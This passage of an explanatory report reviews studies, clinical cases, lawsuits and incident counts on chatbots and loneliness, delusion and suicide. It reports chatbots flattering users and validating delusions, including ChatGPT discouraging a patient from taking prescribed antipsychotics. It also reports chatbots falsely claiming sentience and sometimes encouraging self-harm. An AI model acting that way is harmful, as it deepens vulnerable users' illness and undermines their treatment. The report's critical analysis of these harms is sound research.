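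Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used this design with 2,149 adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia. They sent out four surveys over 12 months, and 979 people completed them all, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, 26–30% of people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, a figure that is high partly because social use included asking for advice on life decisions.

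People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This suggests a cycle, but the evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness comes from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but more use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

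Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that the broader measure captures a more stable view of oneself, which a chatbot is unlikely to change within months. That is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. They asked about house moves, breakups, new relationships and new children, and none of these preceded a rise in chatbot use. This makes explanations like the divorce less likely, though the questions would not have captured a friendship that slowly faded.

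The time between surveys can also affect what researchers find. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. People were lonelier than usual when their internet use was more problematic than usual, but neither predicted the other after 6 or 12 months. Chatbot use could have a similarly short-lived relationship with loneliness, which surveys months apart would miss.

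*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used social media posts instead of surveys. The researchers matched companion users with similar people and compared how the two groups' posts changed over time. Companion users came to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts, though they also wrote more about other people. Matching can only account for what the researchers can observe, and some people might have started using a companion because their lives were already getting worse in ways they had not posted about.

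### Less time with other people

*Living with AI Companions*, a September 2026 panel study by largely the same Stanford team, tested a possible mechanism. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and 439 of them again about a year later. They suggest that companions lower well-being by taking up time that people would otherwise spend with each other.

In the second survey, each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the estimated loss of well-being through reduced company:

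0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

This is tiny, and the chatbot may not have caused it. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. People who already saw few others may have used the chatbot more. Intensive use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later use.

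The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not find out what happened to the heavy users who dropped out. The trial that paid people to stop using AI assistants offers better evidence that AI use reduces time with other people, because its participants reported seeing more people afterwards.

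### Dependence in donated chats, and distress when a companion changes

Nguyen's team read conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty ending a conversation or leaving important decisions to the chatbot. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of 114 conversations, but evidence of harm to the user or the user's relationships in only 12 (10.5%). The team therefore treats overreliance as a warning sign, not as harm in itself. The rates apply only to people willing to share intimate chats, and some harms would never appear in a transcript.

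A company can also upset users by changing or withdrawing a companion they depend on. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 such events on 19 platforms, including OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. Posts in the platforms' Reddit forums immediately showed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language. The increases in suicidal language and several other measures were larger when the change took away more of what had sustained the relationship.

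The study probably exaggerates the average effect because the team included an event only if users had lost their companion entirely or had a documented negative reaction. A forum's tone can also change because upset people post more, even if nobody's mental health has changed. Still, the results are a reason for companies to give users notice and help them through the change, including when they withdraw a companion for safety reasons.

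### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside mental health experts review them, and searched real conversations for matches. It described the estimate as initial and said it might change materially as its methods improved.

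ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives the figure that the Australian Psychological Society reported in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*:

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same percentage of that total would be at least 1.35 million people a week, but the percentage may have changed. Adding up the weekly totals would not give the number of people in a year, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

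The estimate shows how many people could receive a bad reply from ChatGPT when they may be suicidal. It is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, since many people consider suicide anyway. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure of 12.8 million American adults, or roughly one in twenty, who seriously considered it in 2023.

OpenAI also estimated that recent changes had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. The post doesn't give the starting rate in ordinary use, so the number that still fall short can't be calculated. Assuming each of the 1.2 million people received one reply about suicide or self-harm a week, a starting rate of 10% would leave about 42,000 substandard replies a week, and a starting rate of 1% would leave about 4,200.

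### Errors in detecting something rare

As with de-anonymisation, a very low error rate can still produce many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a system checks a million users and flags 1,500 of them, or 0.15%. If it finds 80% of the users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, about 1,000 of the flags are false alarms and only about 500 are correct. Since the system misses a fifth of the real cases, the true number is about 625, or 0.06% of users.

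If the system wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, the false alarms would fall to about 100, and 1,400 of the 1,500 flagged users would be planning suicide. Including those it missed, the total would be about 1,750, or 0.175%. For 800 million users, the published figure of 0.15% could mean either 500,000 people or 1.4 million, depending on a false-alarm rate that is very low in both cases.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, which says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The post does not give the system's error rates or say whether the company corrected the 0.15% for them. Outside researchers could estimate these rates by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and a much larger sample of unflagged ones, but only OpenAI has the conversations.

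OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users, a group that partly overlaps with the previous one, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This estimate has the same difficulty, which may be worse here because attachment is harder to define than a stated suicide plan.

### Heavy users and weakened judgement

Averages across all users also obscure how unevenly people use chatbots for emotional support. In one of two papers covered by *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users, with particular attention to heavy users of the voice mode. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and the heaviest users reported more dependence on ChatGPT. As in the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, people chose how much to use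 it, so dependence may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, examining how a chatbot might weaken a user's judgement. For example, Claude could confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting him, or write a message to a partner that the user then sends word for word. The potential for severe harm appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but was more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Users rated conversations with potential for harm higher than others, much as people rated sycophantic replies higher in the experiments. Anthropic judged this potential from the text of the chats and did not follow what happened to the users.

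### Users who say a chatbot helped

In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve serious attention because the students know things about the moment that usage logs don't capture. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 30 would have recovered without Replika. Surveys of this kind also can't include anyone who has died, so they overrepresent people whom a chatbot helped.

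Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support, asking about both benefits and harms. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three-quarters of the participants said their conversations were helpful often or very often, and 3% said they were harmful that often. Of the 107 people who considered it very important to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 61% said AI helped them do so often or almost every time.

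Even so, 54% had experienced a chatbot encouraging or normalising harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing an unfounded belief. Among those who had actively thought about killing themselves, the share was 67%. People with suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to those without, but more harmful experiences and more reliance on AI. An average satisfaction score would hide this difference. The survey cannot show whether chatbots treat suicidal people worse or whether suicidal people bring up subjects that chatbots handle badly.

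### Whether chatbots replace other help

Most of Varadarajan's participants (71%) were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. The participants' most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden or worry someone (62%). Fewer said that professional help was too expensive (31%) or not available soon enough (29%). For many, the chatbot may therefore have replaced talking to a friend more than seeing a therapist. But 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so for them it may not have replaced a conversation with a friend.

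Ajmani's team collected 53 written accounts from people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. These people turned to AI because they could not reach a professional or feared burdening others. The team recruited them through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so the accounts do not show how often people in crisis use chatbots in place of other help.

Varadarajan's survey also gives some evidence on what people do after a referral, which the scripted tests could not measure. Participants whose chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely than other participants to have contacted a professional. Those whose chatbots had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. This may be because people with supportive friends mention them to the chatbot, which then suggests calling one. But if the suggestion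 itself makes a difference, chatbots that only repeat a hotline number could help more by also suggesting someone the user trusts.

A randomised experiment by Dunn and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that AI can sometimes encourage people to talk to each other. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others used the AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared with the AI were more likely to have the conversation with the real person.

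## Clinical reports and court records on delusion and suicide

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a journal editorial that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. He was acting on a gut feeling after trying ChatGPT himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Users and their relatives then wrote to him with accounts that fitted his warning. Journalists reported similar cases, often as "AI psychosis", though psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations. Doctors were slower to publish, and in October 2025 *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) still had to rely largely on press reports for its overview of the first cases.

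### Two patients in England

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes one of the most detailed cases since then. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI.

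He later gave his doctors a transcript. ChatGPT had offered some sensible advice, such as getting sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but most of its replies supported his beliefs. It wrote that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed", and suggested ways to publicise his revelations. When he asked why he was in hospital, it said that other people could mistake a spiritual awakening for mania, a state of extreme energy and grand ideas. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic doctors had just prescribed. He refused the drug and told the doctors that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

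Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over several weeks, but he was also getting medication, sleep and therapy, so his recovery does not show how much the chatbot had mattered. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. The evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment is stronger, because the advice is in the transcript and he cited it.

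*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of confusion and total insomnia. She believed she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a cold and a mild fever, and doctors investigated physical causes extensively. The messages began long before the hospital visit, but psychosis can also develop unnoticed for months.

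### Searches of health records

Østergaard and two colleagues searched a Danish regional psychiatric service's notes on 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The words appeared in notes on 126 patients. For 38 of them, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or for company.

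The number of such notes rose over time. Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks there are many more cases than the 38 found, since nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots. The researchers say they have not shown a direct causal link.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013% of the total) with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. The 11 Danish patients with delusions were about 0.020% of the Danish total. Both figures include only cases that a clinician happened to record, so they are a poor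 guide to how common the problem is.

Bergson and colleagues say their hospital figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Any agreement would be a coincidence, because OpenAI's figure covers signs in all users' chats, whatever caused them, while the hospital's covers patients whose doctors blamed a chatbot for making their condition worse.

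The Vanderbilt records are more useful as evidence about the patients. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new symptoms in only three previously healthy people. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, or clinicians may look harder for a trigger when a patient has just become ill.

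### Whether the chatbot or the illness comes first

The usual explanation for these cases combines a vulnerable user with a chatbot that agrees too readily. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. For example, a man may suspect he has discovered a new law of physics. The chatbot agrees, because training on users' approval encourages agreement, and invents details that make the idea seem more solid. It also keeps replying all night, when a friend would eventually object or go to bed. Losing sleep can bring on mania in susceptible people, and mania reduces the need for sleep, leaving more time to talk to the chatbot.

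The rival view is that the illness drives the chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more, and at four in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to. People with psychosis had delusions about technology long before AI. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them. On this view, the episode in the transcript would have happened anyway, perhaps with a delusion about a radio or a neighbour instead.

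The two explanations can both be true. The Vanderbilt cases are consistent with the illness starting first and the chatbot making it worse, but they do not prove this.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that users and their relatives had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. Most of the harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o came out that April, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it cannot explain six months of cases on its own. The dates may also cluster in this period because the group started collecting accounts in August 2025, when events from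 that spring and summer would have been easier to remember.

Lost sleep appeared in only 16% of the reports and intensive use in 23%. This is weak evidence against the proposed mechanism, because the form for relatives had no questions about either. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early signal, and say that data from people who seek out a support group cannot show how common the harm is or what caused it.

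### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts decide cases about one person at a time, and they can compel companies to produce records that researchers cannot get. The first prominent case over a chatbot and a suicide began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died at 14 after using the app. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app developer's summary of court files, Garcia alleged that the app was defective and had caused her son's death, and that its makers had been negligent, deceived consumers, profited unjustly and intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She also sued the company's two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

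The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and providing it with services did not make Google responsible.

On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and removed Alphabet from the case, but let the other claims go ahead, including those against Google. At this stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so her ruling did not decide whether the app caused the death.

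The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that point in the case. A ruling that the output was protected speech would have made it much harder to sue over anything a chatbot writes.

She also held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in it, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it. This matters because a plaintiff who proves that a defective product caused an injury may not have to prove that its maker was careless. Defects and ideas could be hard to separate, since a chatbot that tells a lonely boy it loves him is expressing something, but its maker may also have designed it to form attachments.

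No court will decide these questions in this case, because the parties settled. They announced an agreement in principle in January 2026, and on 15 October Garcia and her co-plaintiff dismissed the suit "with prejudice", which means they cannot bring it again. The settlement terms are not in the public file. Moen reports that the settlement was part of a larger one covering numerous claimants, and that three other families' suits against Character.AI also ended that month.

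### Character.AI's limits on minors and its bankruptcy

In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect that November. It removed the feature at the centre of the families' complaints, but only for teenagers the company could identify as minors.

When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and regulators' demands, according to court papers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It owed more than $50 million (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's intellectual property (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The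 filings do not separate the cost of the lawsuits from the cost of running the service, so they do not show how much the families' lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

Two days later, state attorneys general alleged in a court filing that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment despite knowing that its chatbots "posed serious safety risks" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

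### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gradually became their son's "confidant and therapist" and that this led to his suicide. They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to for self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The claims include wrongful death, defective design, negligence, failure to warn and unfair competition (MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*).

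OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the court that November. It said Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said he had shown serious signs of risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The number of referrals is a weaker defence than it may seem, because a chatbot can repeat a hotline number and still handle the rest of the conversation badly, as the scripted audits found. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. His earlier history bears more directly on causation, because it concerns what might have happened without ChatGPT. But it could also count against the company if the chatbot had enough information to detect how vulnerable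 he was.

No court has decided between these accounts. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December, describes families whose lawsuits in San Francisco have not yet established whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

### Later suits by families and states

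The seven suits of November 2025 came from families of people who had died by suicide and from people who said ChatGPT had given them delusions. The survivors allege that they suffered involuntary hospitalization, damaged reputations and debt, according to Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups that filed the suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Joint handling saves time and keeps rulings consistent, but it does not mean the judge has found merit in the claims.

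In June of that year, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged in another suit that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). An October suit concerned the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

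In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Augustin, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, writes that ChatGPT had agreed with Soelberg's sense that he was being watched. Augustin adds that Soelberg had a history of harmful drinking and attempted suicide. Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal suit. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss that suit merely because a related one was under way in a state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

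Google was a defendant in Garcia's case and in other families' suits against Character.AI. No court in those cases decided whether a company that supports a chatbot's maker shares the maker's liability.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight October complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people using ChatGPT.

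The states' suits may be easier to win than the families', because a state does not usually have to prove that a product caused a particular death to show that the company misled consumers about its safety. For the same reason, a victory for the states would not establish that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths in the family suits.

### How many deaths to expect without any effect

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its 800 million weekly users of late 2025 died at this rate, the number of suicides among them in a year would be

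800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

This figure is rough because suicide rates differ several-fold between countries and rise steeply between childhood and adulthood, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. But on any reasonable assumption, the number is in the tens of thousands. Many of these people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died simply because they used it every week.

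If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, the number of suicides among them would change by 720 a year. That is many times the number of deaths in the lawsuits, but it would only change the rate from 9.00 per 100,000 to 9.09 or 8.91. Nobody knows the expected rate among ChatGPT's users precisely enough to detect such a small difference.

Case reports cannot even show whether the overall effect is good or bad. If ChatGPT contributed to 500 deaths in a year and prevented 1,220, the total would fall by 720, but courts would hear about only some of the 500, because prevented deaths do not lead to lawsuits. If those numbers were reversed, the total would rise by 720, but the public record might look much the same, since few bereaved families go to court.

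The calculation is not a defence in an individual case. A drug that saves thousands of people can still kill a patient because its label omits a warning, and the same is true of a chatbot with a defective safeguard. A court deciding such a case needs evidence about the person involved.

### What chat logs add

Most of that evidence is in the chat logs. A log can show whether a delusion appeared before or after the chatbot first mentioned it, and whether the user asked for agreement. The transcript for the man who took psilocybin contained no request for supportive replies, though he might have made one in another chat.

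Moore and colleagues collected chatbot logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or from their families. One of the users had died by suicide. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages in the logs. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

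The researchers manually checked all 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts that users expressed.

These percentages describe 19 people chosen because something had gone wrong. The team had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, so it could not tell whether the flattery was unusual or normal for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the messages whose model was known. The logs also omit much of a person's life, which may include a lost job, a missed prescription or a visit from a friend.

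### How incident databases count

Several organisations keep public databases of harm from AI, mostly compiled from news reports. The number of recorded incidents goes up when chatbots do more harm, but also when more people use them or journalists take more interest. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched two of these databases for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

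| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual incidents left in the OECD's monitor after removing duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |

The increase over the same two years can therefore be threefold or more than 5,000-fold. Nearly all of the larger increase comes from two general reports, one of which is OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

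The OECD's monitor also lists the Danish health-record study as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (OECD, 2026). The entry's AI-written summary mentions 54,000 patients and says chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health. The researchers found possible harm in 38 of those patients and declined to say what caused it.

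Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and extended the result to other chatbots. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots replied badly in 2.4 million (60%) of the 2024 conversations and 4 million (about 33%) of those in 2025.

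The direction is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on one company's figures. OpenAI measured its models on especially difficult conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary ones was probably lower in both years. The researchers also assumed that the 0.15% applied throughout, so their estimate of exposure grows only because the number of users does. Their model gives a 59% probability that use is growing while harm per conversation falls. A bad reply does not necessarily harm anyone, so even a perfect count of bad replies would not give the number of people harmed.

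### Studies that could estimate an effect

The most direct test would be an experiment in which a company randomly gave users one of two versions of its safeguards, both acceptable to clinicians, and compared the number of suicides in each group. If OpenAI divided 800 million users equally and learned of every death for a year, each group would include about 36,000 suicides. A 1% difference would be 360 deaths, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a fifth of the time. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2% or more.

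A smaller experiment could work better among people at high risk. Suppose OpenAI randomly assigned a million users whose chats showed signs of suicidal planning to one of two safeguards, and 500 in every 100,000 would otherwise die within a year. Each half would include about 2,500 deaths, enough to detect a difference of about 8%. Suicide attempts and emergency visits are more common than deaths, so the experiment could detect smaller effects on them. The company would need users' consent to link their chats to health records, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Comparing two safeguards would also not show whether having a chatbot is better than having none.

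To study delusions, hospitals could start by asking every new psychiatric patient about chatbot use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. Researchers could then compare each patient's use in the week before symptoms appeared with their use in earlier weeks. Early illness might still have increased the use, so researchers would also need chat logs and dated accounts from relatives to establish whether the illness or the increased use came first.

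Companies could also help by recording when each group of users received a new model. If an update reached some countries a month before others, and admissions for mania rose in the same order, the illness itself would be unlikely to explain the pattern, because patients do not control release dates. Researchers could make this comparison without reading anyone's chats, but they would need the release dates, the number of users in each place and admission records complete enough to reveal a small change.
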